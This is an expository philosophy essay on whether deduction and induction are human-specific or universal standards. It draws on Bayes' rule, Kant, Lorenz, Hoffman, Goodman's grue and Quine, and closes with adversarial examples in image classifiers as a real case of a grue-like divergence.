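# Could reason differ between kinds of minds? Deduction, induction and the case for a universal standard

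## What deduction and induction are, and what "specific to humans" could mean

Philosophers and logicians most often distinguish two kinds of reasoning, deduction and induction. Deduction is working out what must be true if certain other things are true, and induction is drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Everyday thought, mathematics and the sciences all depend on both. Philosophers have long asked whether the two are features of the human mind, as the human range of hearing is, or standards that apply to anything that thinks. This is really several questions, and separating them requires some definitions.

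### Deduction and validity

Someone tosses a coin and it rolls under a table. The coin landed heads or tails. It did not land heads. So it landed tails.

The first two statements are the premises and the third is the conclusion. Deduction is reasoning whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true, and logicians call an argument with this property valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives one definition of a valid argument as one where no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion untrue. "The coin is round, so it fell tails" is invalid even if the coin is round and did fall tails, because a round coin can fall heads.

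An argument can also be valid with false premises. Suppose the coin landed on its edge against a table leg. Then it fell neither heads nor tails, so the first premise and the conclusion are both false, but the argument is still valid. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises "sound".

The argument is valid because of its form: A or B; not A; so B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives an example with the same form: Ann is at the museum or at the concert; she is not at the museum; so she is at the concert. The form does not refer to coins or concerts. It also does not refer to anyone who reasons, which is a large part of why many people think deduction could not be peculiar to humans.

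### Induction

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, where the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, an observer sees a hundred ravens, all of them black, and concludes that the next raven will be black. The next raven may still be white, even if every observation was correct.

Support of this kind comes in degrees, while validity is all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) uses the example of a random sample of 3,200 black ravens, which supports the conclusion better than a sample of ten would. Discovering one white raven can ruin a good inductive argument, but in standard logic no extra premise can make the argument about the coin invalid.

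Some writers use "induction" more widely. Carnap applied the word to all reasoning whose conclusion goes beyond the content of the premises, including a physicist's proposal of a law and a meteorologist's forecast. Textbooks also disagree about how to draw the line between deduction and induction, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* shows. A popular approach classifies an argument by what the arguer intends, with the odd result that the same words can be a deduction from one speaker and an induction from another. Defining the two by the relation between premises and conclusion avoids this, but it doesn't answer Hume's question, known as the problem of induction, of what justifies drawing a conclusion about the next raven from the ravens already seen.

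### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The usual way to put numbers on partial support is to treat probability as degree of belief. A mind's confidence in a statement is a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the mind's confidence levels in them add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the mind sets its confidence in each possibility the evidence rules out to 0, then scales up the rest in proportion so they add up to 1 again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating in these two steps.

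*PaC Exercise 1.10* (2021) gives a standard example of how this works. Someone picks at random between a fair coin and one with heads on both sides, then tosses the chosen coin. It lands heads. How confident should an onlooker be that it is the two-headed coin?

Before the toss there are four equally likely possibilities: the fair coin falls heads, the fair coin falls tails, the two-headed coin lands with one face up, or it lands with the other face up. Each gets 1/4. Seeing heads eliminates only the fair coin's tails. The remaining three possibilities scale up to 1/3 each, and two of them involve the two-headed coin, so the answer is 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

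P(two-headed | heads) = P(heads | two-headed) × P(two-headed) ÷ P(heads) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ 3/4 = 2/3

The vertical bar means "given that". P(two-headed) is the prior, the probability the onlooker gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Here it is 1/2. P(heads) is the overall chance of heads, which is 3/4, with 1/2 coming from the two-headed coin and 1/4 from the fair one.

If the same coin falls heads again, confidence that it is two-headed rises to 4/5, leaving 1/5 for the fair coin. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Probability and Statistics for Engineers Quiz 2 solution* (2019) gives 1/5 as the answer. More heads would push confidence in the two-headed coin closer to 1 without reaching it. A single tails would drop it to 0, and the update would then match a deduction: the coin is fair or two-headed, it is not two-headed, so it is fair.

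The prior matters a good deal. An onlooker who began only 1 per cent confident that the coin was a trick one would, by the same rule, be about 2 per cent confident after the first heads. The prior matters even more with the ravens. Bayes' rule alone does not settle whether a hundred black ravens should make anyone more confident that the next will be black, because some priors raise that confidence, some lower it and some leave it unchanged, and all of them are consistent with the mathematics of probability.

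### Implication and inference

In *Logic and Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) distinguishes implication, a relation between statements, from inference, a change of belief made by a mind. Calling deduction "reasoning" confuses them. The two premises about the coin imply that it fell tails whether or not anybody thinks about it, but that doesn't settle what somebody who believes the premises should do next.

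Suppose she looks under the table and sees the coin lying heads up. She should give up the belief that it did not fall heads; perhaps the friend who told her so misread the coin. It would be absurd for her to believe that it fell tails just because her other beliefs imply it. If she finds the coin on its edge, she should give up the belief that it fell heads or tails. The argument is still valid in both cases, because its validity means that "heads or tails", "not heads" and "not tails" cannot all be true, not that any particular one of them is false.

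Harman therefore described reasoning as a procedure for revising one's beliefs, in which a reasoner drops old beliefs as well as adding new ones. His main example was modus ponens, the pattern that takes "p" and "if p then q" to "q". This pattern has no exceptions as a fact about implication, but it has many as advice to believe "q" whenever you believe the two premises. Sometimes "q" is too implausible to believe, and sometimes it is useless. For example, the premises about the coin also imply that it fell tails or snow is green, and a mind that stored every such consequence would have no room for anything else. Harman thought that even the advice to avoid contradictions has exceptions. A person who finds a contradiction in her beliefs, and has no time to trace its source, may do best to keep it isolated and carry on.

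The same goes for probability. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, pointed out that the formal theories of logic and probability are neither descriptions of how people think nor instructions for thinking. As mathematics, Bayes' rule relates some numbers to others. The further claim that a mind ought to adjust its confidence to match needs its own defence.

Most philosophers accept the distinction but doubt that the gap is as wide as Harman made it. John MacFarlane's *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* shows how logic yields advice when combined with a norm from outside logic, such as "Don't judge what isn't true!" Others look for a more modest principle connecting logic and reasoning, for instance that nobody ought to believe the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion. This fits the coin example well, since it requires some change of mind without dictating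 which. But it runs into trouble with a careful author who has checked and believes each statement in her book, and also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, because other authors' books generally do. She believes every premise and disbelieves their conjunction, yet she seems sensible. Harman himself felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special role in reasoning, though he could not find it.

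The distinction also undermines the usual comparison between deduction and induction. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”*, called that comparison misleading because the guarantee in deduction applies to the relation between premises and conclusion, and a person may still have good reason not to draw the conclusion. So "do other minds deduce?" could ask which implications hold, or how those minds change their beliefs.

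### Four ways in which minds could differ

When two minds part company over the same coin, the source of the difference could lie in any of four places.

| Difference in | What it amounts to | With the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The minds reason alike from different information | One sees the coin land, the other only hears it |
| Concepts | The minds sort the same information into different kinds | One sorts tosses into heads and tails, the other into near the table and far from it |
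| Procedure | The minds take different steps, both answerable to the same test of correctness | One goes through the premises in words, the other pictures both outcomes and crosses one out |
| Standard | What counts as correct reasoning is itself different for the two minds | For one, the premises establish that the coin fell tails; for the other they do not, and neither is mistaken |

Only a difference in standard would make reason itself relative to a kind of mind, because there would then be no shared way to check the reasoning. The mind that heard the coin and the mind that saw it can pool what they know, and if they reason alike they will then agree. A mind without the concepts of heads and tails has no opinion on whether the coin fell tails, but this does not contradict the human argument or make it less valid. People who add on paper and people who add on an abacus follow different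 steps, but anyone can check both against the same sum.

Paul Boghossian, in *Epistemic Relativism*, made a similar point about the justification of belief. Nearly everyone agrees that what a person may reasonably believe depends on her evidence, which is not relativism. The relativist holds that it also depends on the system of rules that she, or whoever is judging her, uses to decide what supports what. The relativist must add that no fact makes one such system more correct than the others. Otherwise, one system could be right and the rest wrong. So accepting different rules is not enough to give two minds different standards. For example, a gambler who thinks that five heads in a row make tails more likely on the next toss of a fair coin accepts a rule that statisticians reject, and he is wrong.

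The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Epistemic relativism*, used "relativism" more broadly, for any account on which the best way of reasoning depends on who is using it and where. He imagined two people, one who reasons normally and one who reasons madly, whose senses a demon suddenly starts to deceive. In the demon's world, the mad method may well produce more true beliefs. The better method has changed with the surroundings, but the test is still how well a method gains true beliefs and avoids false ones. Because that test is the same for both people, this is a difference in procedure by the definitions in the table. Boghossian compares this kind of difference to table manners. Slurping noodles is rude in one country and polite in another, but the same rule, to do as the locals do, applies in both.

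Priors are harder to classify. Two onlookers with different priors see the same toss and end up at 67 per cent and 2 per cent. If the more suspicious one knows that the coin's owner is a magician, they differ in evidence. If they differ for no reason, whether either is mistaken depends on whether priors can be right or wrong. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is consistent with the laws of probability. Boghossian found this extremely implausible, since it would let the craziest beliefs count as justified. But subjective Bayesians still hold every mind to the same laws of probability and the same rule for updating, so their view is not full relativism.

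### Whether minds do differ, and whether they ought to

Whether other minds infer as humans do is a factual question, which experiments and observation can help answer. Whether they should is a normative question about which ways of reasoning are good. Stich made this distinction for differences among people in *Cognitive pluralism*, and it also applies to other kinds of minds. He used "descriptive pluralism" for the claim that people reason in significantly different ways, and "normative pluralism" for the claim that quite different ways of reasoning may be equally good. Both are matters of degree, but people who differ only in speed, cleverness or the order in which they try their strategies are not evidence of descriptive pluralism.

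Either claim could be true without the other. Minds might reason in very different ways, only one of which is any good. Or all existing minds might reason alike, although some unused method would serve equally well. Stich's comparison with grammar shows why the normative question is pressing. People who learn that another country has a different grammar rarely wonder which grammar is correct, but they usually do wonder which rules are correct when they learn that others form their beliefs by quite different ones. Few are content to call all the rules equally good. The two questions would be much more closely linked if psychologism were true, that is, if the laws of logic rested on facts about how minds think.

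"Deduction is specific to humans" could mean that only humans deduce, that humans deduce by steps of their own, or that the rules of deduction apply only to humans. These claims need different evidence. A finding that no other animal can locate food by ruling out the places where it isn't would support the first claim. But it would not show that an animal that knew the food was in one of two boxes, and that the first was empty, could be correct to conclude that the second was empty too.

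## How perception and access to information shape what a mind can infer

The most familiar argument that reason is peculiar to humans starts from the senses. Other animals perceive things that people do not, and what a mind can work out depends on what it perceives. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. What a mind perceives depends on its senses and nervous system, which differ from one kind of being to another.
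2. Everything a mind knows about the world reaches it through what it perceives.
3. A mind's habits of drawing conclusions come from the same biological history as its senses.
4. No mind can set its own senses and habits aside and compare them with the world as it is.
5. So the rules that humans call correct reasoning are correct only for humans.

### Kant on perceiving and thinking

Immanuel Kant accepted that no mind can know things apart from its own way of perceiving them, but he rejected the conclusion. His *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) divides knowledge between two abilities. Sensibility is the ability to receive impressions from things, and understanding is the ability to think about those impressions by applying concepts to them.

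Kant assigned space and time to sensibility, and his main evidence was geometry. People know that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and they seem to know that this must be so, which they could not learn by looking at triangles. Someone who had learnt about space by induction could report only that nobody had yet found a space with more than three dimensions. Kant's explanation was that humans impose a spatial arrangement on whatever they perceive, so they can know that arrangement in advance. It follows that people can speak of space "solely from the human standpoint". Colours might look different to different people, but Kant was certain that all humans perceive things in space and time. He thought nobody could judge whether other thinking beings do too.

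Geometry has since become a problem for this account. Nineteenth-century mathematicians developed consistent geometries that differ from the one Kant knew, and Einstein's theory of gravity uses one of them. People were able to reason beyond the form of their perception, whatever that form is.

Kant argued that concepts such as cause and substance apply to the objects of any perception, "like or unlike ours", as long as the mind receives its objects from elsewhere. A divine mind whose thinking brought its objects into existence would have no use for these concepts. In his view, every other mind has to connect separate impressions into judgements about things. Kant called a mind "discursive" if it knows things by applying concepts to what it is given, and a being could be discursive without perceiving in space or time. The rule against contradictions applies even more widely. In a reply to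 his critic Johann Eberhard, which G. Anthony Bruno's *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us* quotes, Kant wrote that the rule is valid for everything anyone can think, whether or not the senses could present it.

So for Kant, a mind with different senses from ours would not necessarily have a different logic. But he admitted that nobody can explain why human minds judge in just these ways and no others, any more than why they perceive in space and time. Biologists later offered an explanation that was less favorable to a universal logic.

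### Perceptual worlds and inherited forms of thought

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each animal has its own perceptual world, made up of the things that matter to it. A tick, for example, picks out from its surroundings the butyric acid that mammals give off through their skin. Uexküll thought it an illusion that all living beings share one space and one time.

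Uexküll found similar differences within a single person. If an experimenter places the points of a compass a little over a centimetre apart on the nape of someone's neck, she feels two points. As the compass moves down her back, the points seem to draw together until she feels only one. But she can learn from a mirror that there are still two, and nobody supposes that she uses one logic for her neck and another for her back. He likewise worked out what matters to a tick without perceiving as a tick does.

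Konrad Lorenz argued in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941) that Kant's forms of perception and thought evolved. On his account, people are born ready to perceive things in space and to look for causes because natural selection fitted their ancestors' brains to the world, just as a foal is born with hooves suited to the steppe and a fish hatches with fins suited to water. These forms precede all of an individual's experience, but the species acquired them through long interaction with its surroundings. Lorenz saw no more reason to think that the human mind gives nature its laws than that a fin gives water its properties.

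Lorenz applied this to logic and arithmetic as well as to perception. He thought it arrogant to claim that even an angel would have to obey human laws of thought. To show that a rational being could do without numbers, he imagined one that measures water by the tension of a rubber balloon instead of by counting jugfuls. It might calculate curves immediately, where people need calculus. It would also reject "two times two equals four", arguing that no two rams or atoms are exactly equal. Lorenz judged that it would be as correct by its system as we are by ours.

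The two minds use different concepts and procedures, but this does not give them different standards. Someone who adds two rams to two rams and gets four is not claiming that the rams weigh the same. The counter can therefore be right about how many things there are even if the balloon-measurer is right that no two things are exactly equal. They could test their methods against each other by predicting whether the water in a barrel will burst a particular balloon.

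Lorenz's remarks on animals support the same view. A water shrew learns its paths by rote, as a sequence of movements, and does not notice a short cut even where two loops of the path almost touch. A sewer rat soon finds it. Lorenz called the shrew's ordering of places entirely correct as far as it goes, and said that humans perceive the same order and a great deal more. He compared animal minds to cross-stitch embroidery, which builds a round flower out of small squares. The squares come from the stitching, and a finer stitch would follow the curve more closely. When very different animals cope with the same feature of the world, he trusted their agreement as a judge trusts the agreement of independent witnesses. These comparisons rely on a single test for shrews, rats and people: how much of the world each gets right.

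### Alien science and alien mathematics

In the 1980s the philosopher Nicholas Rescher applied similar ideas to science on other planets. He argued that science develops through interaction between nature and inquirers with particular senses, needs and surroundings. Alien scientists might therefore use a different kind of mathematics, ask different questions and sort phenomena under different concepts. For example, beings in a dark ocean under ice might know a great deal about pressure and sound but never have begun astronomy. Their science would be hard to compare with ours, but it would not contradict ours just because it covered different subjects.

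In a stronger, popular version of the argument, mathematics itself is a human product. Mathematicians prove results from axioms rather than by observation, so mathematics seems to come from inside the mind. People also divide everything they meet into separate units, and perhaps they find numbers in the world, or spirals in seashells, because they cannot help putting them there. On this view, getting a rocket into space with mathematics shows only that mathematics is a good tool for creatures like us. A being with no concept of separate things might do advanced science in ways no human would recognise.

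The history of astronomy makes it hard to believe that minds simply project patterns onto the world. Johannes Kepler first tried to explain the spacing of the planets' orbits with a nest of regular solids, which he found beautiful. He later found that the recorded positions of Mars fitted an ellipse. If he had only been projecting patterns onto the sky, he could have kept the one he liked. Conservation of momentum is also hard to explain as a projection. Anyone who adds up mass times velocity for a set of colliding balls will get the same total in each direction before and after the collision, provided nothing outside interferes.

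Momentum depends on ideas of position, movement and time, which another being may lack. Somebody who thinks mathematics is human can raise this as an objection, but a being without those ideas would not disagree with us about momentum, just as a mind without the concepts of heads and tails does not disagree with us about a coin toss. What follows from a set of axioms also follows from them in a made-up world. Aliens may find human axioms boring, which would explain why they had never proved our theorems, but the theorems would still be true.

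### Two foragers and a hundred mushrooms

Two minds with different senses can reach very different conclusions about the same things. For example, 100 mushrooms might look alike to human eyes even though half of them reflect ultraviolet light.

| | Poisonous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect ultraviolet | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Do not reflect it | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

One forager cannot see ultraviolet. It knows that half of the mushrooms are poisonous and cannot tell one from another, so it gives each a 50 per cent chance of being poisonous. A second forager sees ultraviolet and knows the figures for both groups. It gives the mushrooms that reflect ultraviolet a 90 per cent chance and the others 10 per cent. Both are right, and both use Bayes' rule. For a mushroom that reflects ultraviolet, the second forager's calculation is:

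P(poisonous | reflects) = P(reflects | poisonous) × P(poisonous) ÷ P(reflects) = (45/50 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 9/10

The first forager always answers 50 per cent, the average of 90 and 10, because it perceives nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

If each forager will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent, the first goes hungry, while the second eats 50 mushrooms, 5 of them poisonous. But the first can reach the second's estimates of 90 and 10 per cent if it gets an ultraviolet camera, or if the second sorts the mushrooms into two baskets and explains the difference. The first forager does not need to know what ultraviolet looks like. Humans learnt that ultraviolet light exists in much this way when Johann Ritter found in 1801 that a silver salt darkened quickly just beyond the violet end of the spectrum, where he could see no light.

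### What the net leaves out

The first forager knows less than the second, but its beliefs about the mushrooms are accurate. Limited access can also mislead. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington described a man who studies sea life using a net with two-inch holes. After many catches, he concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. When an onlooker objects that small creatures slip through the net, the man replies that whatever his net can't catch isn't fish.

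This is a selection effect, because the way the evidence reached the man made some cases more likely to turn up than others. By Bayes' rule, the lengths in the catch should not change his confidence in the claim about length, since the net would bring up only large creatures whether or not the sea contained small ones. The claim about gills may still be false, but the catch is some evidence for it, because whether a creature slips through the holes does not depend on whether it has gills.

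Anyone who examined the net could have predicted the result about length without going to sea, and Eddington believed that some basic laws of physics come from our methods of observation in the same way. This is close to Kant's explanation of geometry. But a person who knows about the net can correct for it. The man could borrow a finer net, or look for small fish in the stomachs of large ones. His reply to the onlooker makes his law true only by changing the meaning of "fish", so the law is no longer about everything in the sea.

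Other creatures' senses can also cause selection effects. Suppose that insects reach the mushrooms first and eat 40 of the 50 that do not reflect ultraviolet, 4 of them poisonous. Of the 60 mushrooms that remain, 46 are poisonous. A forager blind to ultraviolet that samples these will put the risk at about 77 per cent. This estimate is correct for the mushrooms the insects left but much too high for the next wood, where the insects have not been. The forager's rule is sound, but the forager has no reason to suspect that its sample is biased. Human senses may well have gaps that nobody has thought to look for.

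### Whether evolution favours true perception

Lorenz assumed that evolved senses fit the world at least roughly, but the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies this. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he described space, time, physical objects and causality as "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight". His formal case is a theorem about creatures competing for territory, which he and four co-authors, including Prakash and Stephens, proved in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

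In the model, the world can be in many states, such as different amounts of water in a territory. A creature has only a few sensory states, say four colours, and a fixed rule maps each amount of water to a colour. Each amount also has a payoff in fitness, the creature's prospects of surviving and reproducing. The payoff need not rise with the amount, since too little water kills by thirst and too much by drowning. The creature senses the colours of several territories and picks one. The model assumes that the creature already has the correct payoffs, prior and rule linking amounts to colours.

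Prakash and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between colours. A "truth" creature finds the most probable state of the world behind each colour and picks the colour for which that state has the highest payoff. A "fitness-only" creature averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind each colour, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the colour with the highest average. The two creatures can pick different colours. As an invented example, suppose three states could lie behind each colour, one with a probability of 40 per cent and two with 30 per cent each.

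| Colour | Payoff of the most probable state | Payoff of each other state | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |

The truth creature chooses red, because 10 is more than 5, and earns 4 on average, while the fitness-only creature chooses blue and earns 5.6. In a very large population, a type that earns at least as much as its rival against every opponent, and more against some, eventually takes over. The researchers found that selection against true perception grows stronger as the world or the creature's senses become more complex. They concluded that the senses evolved to guide behaviour and hide reality, much as the icons on a computer desktop hide the circuits.

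The theorem gives less support to this conclusion than its name suggests. Both creatures have the same senses, and their choices depend on the same probabilities, calculated with Bayes' rule. The loser keeps only its single best guess about the state of the world. A creature that kept an accurate probability for every possible state and chose by average payoff would make the same choices as the fitness-only creature. So the model shows that acting only on one's best guess is a poor way to choose, even for someone who perceives the world accurately. Hoffman's side can fairly reply that the winner doesn't need to represent the world at all, since evolution could link each colour directly to a payoff.

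That answer works best for a creature with one task. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva considers creatures that must use the same senses for many tasks, such as finding fruit, avoiding predators and choosing mates. He proves that selection then favours senses that distinguish any two states of the world that differ in a way that matters to one of the creature's tasks, as far as its capacity allows. The senses can merge states that make no difference to any task without losing anything useful. Dalla Riva measures the loss from merging as the average squared error in estimating what a task requires. In the mushroom example, if a poisonous mushroom counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, the error is 0.25 for the forager blind to ultraviolet and 0.09 for the other. A creature that never eats mushrooms loses nothing by this blindness. On this account, evolution produces a partial picture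 of the world suited to the animal's needs, which is close to what Uexküll described.

Another objection, from Bagwell's *Debunking interface theory* (2023), is that Hoffman's case defeats itself. People learnt about evolution by looking at fossils and animals, which on Hoffman's view are only icons. One defence appeals to Universal Darwinism, the idea that selection works on anything that copies itself with variations, whatever the world is made of. Bagwell argues that this defence leads to a fatal dilemma.

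Even if the defence succeeds for biology, anyone extending the result from perception to reasoning has a harder problem, because the proof itself uses deduction and the mathematics of probability. If evolution distorted those too, nobody has good reason to accept the theorem. If it left them intact, then a mind can have distorted perception and still reason soundly. This doesn't prove that human logic is reliable. A determined sceptic might use logic to argue that logic is unreliable, then give up both the logic and the argument, but she would also lose her reason for thinking that other minds have different standards.

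### What the argument still needs

If "inference is specific to each species" means that different species reach different conclusions, it is often true. The foragers reach different conclusions because they perceive different things.

If the claim that reason differs between kinds of minds is about habits of inference, facts about the senses do not settle it. Lorenz's view that the senses and thought share a history allows for different habits, but his own example of fins suggests that habits could also be similar. Fins evolved separately in fishes, mammals, squid and other groups because all of them had to move through water. Minds with separate histories might likewise develop similar ways of learning because they face similar demands.

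To conclude that human rules are correct only for humans, one must also assume that a mind's own senses and history determine which rules are correct for it. Neither Uexküll's tick nor Lorenz's shrew supports this assumption, but we can test it with the mushroom example. A third forager might see ultraviolet, know every figure in the table, and still give the mushrooms that reflect ultraviolet a 10 per cent chance of being poisonous. Better eyesight would not change its answer, so it does follow a different rule. But if it eats all 50 of those mushrooms, 45 will poison it. Anyone who says that it reasons correctly by its own standard would have to explain why the poisonings do not count against the rule, and its eyesight could not explain that.

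Sharing evidence is harder than this example makes it look. The two foragers can pool what they know because both are willing to sort mushrooms by how they look in ultraviolet light. But the mushrooms also differ in weight, distance from the nearest oak and the day of the week they came up. A camera cannot show a forager which of these differences to learn from.

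## How concepts decide what experience teaches

Suppose a forager has eaten twenty white mushrooms, all on weekdays, without falling ill. She could conclude that white mushrooms are safe, or that mushrooms are safe on weekdays. Her meals fit both conclusions equally well, but she would need the first to justify eating a white mushroom on a Sunday and the second to justify eating a brown one on a Monday. Most people feel that she should generalise from the colour and not from the day of the week. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard that preference is to defend.

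### Green and grue

A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper conducts electricity. But one man in a room being a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* uses these cases to show that the form of an inductive argument can't be what makes it good, because both arguments have the same form. Goodman called a concept "projectible" if its past instances support predictions about new ones. He then invented a word to show how hard it is to say which concepts are projectible.

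A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a miner dug up and examined in 1900 is always grue, and so is a blue sapphire that nobody sees until 2050.

Suppose a gemologist has examined 1,000 emeralds, all before 2040, and all of them were green. They were therefore all grue as well. She could correctly describe every emerald with either word, and then reason that the next one will be like the others.

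| | With "green" | With "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far | 1,000 emeralds, all green | 1,000 emeralds, all grue |
| Conclusion | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue |
| First emerald examined after 2040 | Green | Grue, and therefore blue |

The predictions contradict each other, yet they rest on the same evidence and the same form of argument. Bayes' rule doesn't help her choose between them, because the probability that her 1,000 stones would look as they did is 1 whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. Seeing the stones therefore doesn't change the ratio between her confidence in the two hypotheses, and any preference for green must come from her priors. Green has other rivals too, since anyone can define another word that switches to red, or switches in 2041.

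The obvious reply is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule of this kind, on which only purely qualitative words, whose definitions mention no particular time or place, are fit for induction. Goodman answered with a second invented word. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2040 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as her basic colour words would need a date to explain ours:

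- green: examined before 2040 and grue, or not examined before 2040 and bleen
- blue: examined before 2040 and bleen, or not examined before 2040 and grue

To her, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Each pair of words can be defined in terms of the other in the same way, so we can't tell from the grammar or the definitions which pair is natural.

Human eyesight does not by itself break the symmetry between green and grue. People can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue they need to know when somebody first examined it. However, an engineer could build a detector that lights up for grue stones, and someone who had only this detector would have to look up the date to find out whether a stone was green. The detector would contain some record of dates, which a human eye does not, but this counts against it only for someone who already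 has a reason to think that kinds which depend on dates are worse for prediction.

Minds with different concepts can draw contradictory predictions from the same evidence. The mind without the concepts of heads and tails didn't disagree with us about how the coin fell, because it had no opinion. The grue-speaker does disagree with us about the first emerald of 2040, even though she has seen the same stones and follows the same advice to expect more of what she has already seen. A green emerald in 2040 would refute "all emeralds are grue" in her language as well as in ours. But she could then switch to a word that means green until 2041 and blue afterwards, and all 1,001 emeralds would fit that word too.

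### Goodman's appeal to past use

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better "entrenched" than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better-entrenched terms overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some support, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. If neither of two conflicting hypotheses has the better-entrenched terms, neither is projectible. Uses of any other word that applies to the same things also count towards a word's entrenchment.

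The same rule would favour "grue" over "green" for a people who had always made their predictions with "grue", because "grue" would be entrenched for them and "green" would seem contrived. Goodman accepted this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he made projectibility depend on the language people use and have used. This fitted his broader "irrealism", the view that there are many right versions of the world and no single world behind them. On his account, two minds with different histories could make incompatible predictions before 2040 without either breaking a rule of induction.

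Entrenchment is harder to apply to a mind that has no history. A baby has made no predictions in any language, so nothing is entrenched for her, yet she soon expects some things and not others. She must already treat some things as more alike than others.

### Quine's innate sense of similarity

W. V. Quine started from this point in his essay "Natural Kinds". In an example that the encyclopedia article *Natural kind* takes from him, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If everything seemed equally similar to the animal, it would apply what it learned from the red circle to everything or to nothing. A learner needs some standard of similarity to learn anything, so it can't get all its standards from experience. The same is true of machines and aliens, but the argument doesn't show which standard each kind of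 learner starts with.

Like Lorenz, Quine explained the human standard of similarity by natural selection. A sense of similarity that roughly matches the course of events helps an animal escape predators and catch prey. Quine also used this idea to explain how people agree in conversation. When two people both say "rabbit", they see the animal from different angles and with different nerve endings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought they could learn the same word because they had inherited standards of similarity that were already in harmony.

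In the passage from "Natural Kinds" that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine described how a person's inherited sense of similarity changes as she grows up, and how science eventually replaces it with standards drawn from theory. Whales look like fish, but biologists class them with mammals, and that grouping is a better guide to whether whales have lungs.

A mind that evolved elsewhere might therefore begin with kinds that seem bizarre to us. But both it and we could revise our kinds when predictions failed, and because we face the same regularities, our kinds might become more alike. Quine gives a reason to hope for this but doesn't prove it.

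Quine also does not solve the original riddle. Until 2040, a creature born expecting green emeralds and one born expecting grue emeralds will expect exactly the same thing of every emerald they meet, so natural selection can't have favoured either expectation for its success. The grue creature might need extra brain tissue to keep track of dates, but needing less brain tissue doesn't make an expectation true. Evolution can explain why people favour "green", but it can't show that "green" will go on working unless one assumes that the future will resemble the past in the respects that people already care about. Quine knew that he was using science to explain science, and he did not believe in any outside standpoint from which to do better.

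### Patterns that image classifiers use and people do not

Image classifiers are programs whose learning history is very unlike ours. Engineers show a classifier many labelled photographs, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it labels them correctly. In the 2010s researchers found that they could make an accurate classifier label a picture of a dog "cat" by changing the picture so slightly that no person would notice. Many thought these altered pictures, known as adversarial examples, exposed bugs in the program.

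Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the classifiers were detecting real patterns in the photographs. They called a pattern a "non-robust feature" if it helps predict the right label but a tiny change to the picture can make it indicate the wrong one. A dog's overall shape is robust, since adjusting each pixel a little can't turn it into a cat's shape.

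Their main experiment used a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they picked a class at random, say "cat". They altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "cat".
3. They relabelled the altered photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
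4. They trained a new classifier on these relabelled photographs alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their proper labels.

To a person, the new training set would look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, ships and frogs. The new classifier still got about 63 per cent of the ordinary test photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 95 per cent for training on the original photographs. In a harsher version, the researchers gave every photograph of a given class the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible shapes would lead to wrong answers. A classifier trained on this version still scored about 44 per cent. Since the shapes could only mislead it, it must have learnt from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

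This is close to a real case of grue. A person who classifies by shape and a network that relies partly on faint patterns will mostly label ordinary photographs the same way. Their labels differ when somebody alters a picture so that its shape fits one label and its pattern fits another. The network's training didn't specify that it should use shape, just as the emeralds the gemologist examined didn't determine that she should use the concept "green".

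Later work has made the result look less general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examined whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of pictures. Non-robust features were much less useful there, while ordinary features carried over well, so the non-robust ones behave more like shortcuts for one type of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates altered pictures that exploit non-robust features, which are patterns in the data, from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular trained network.

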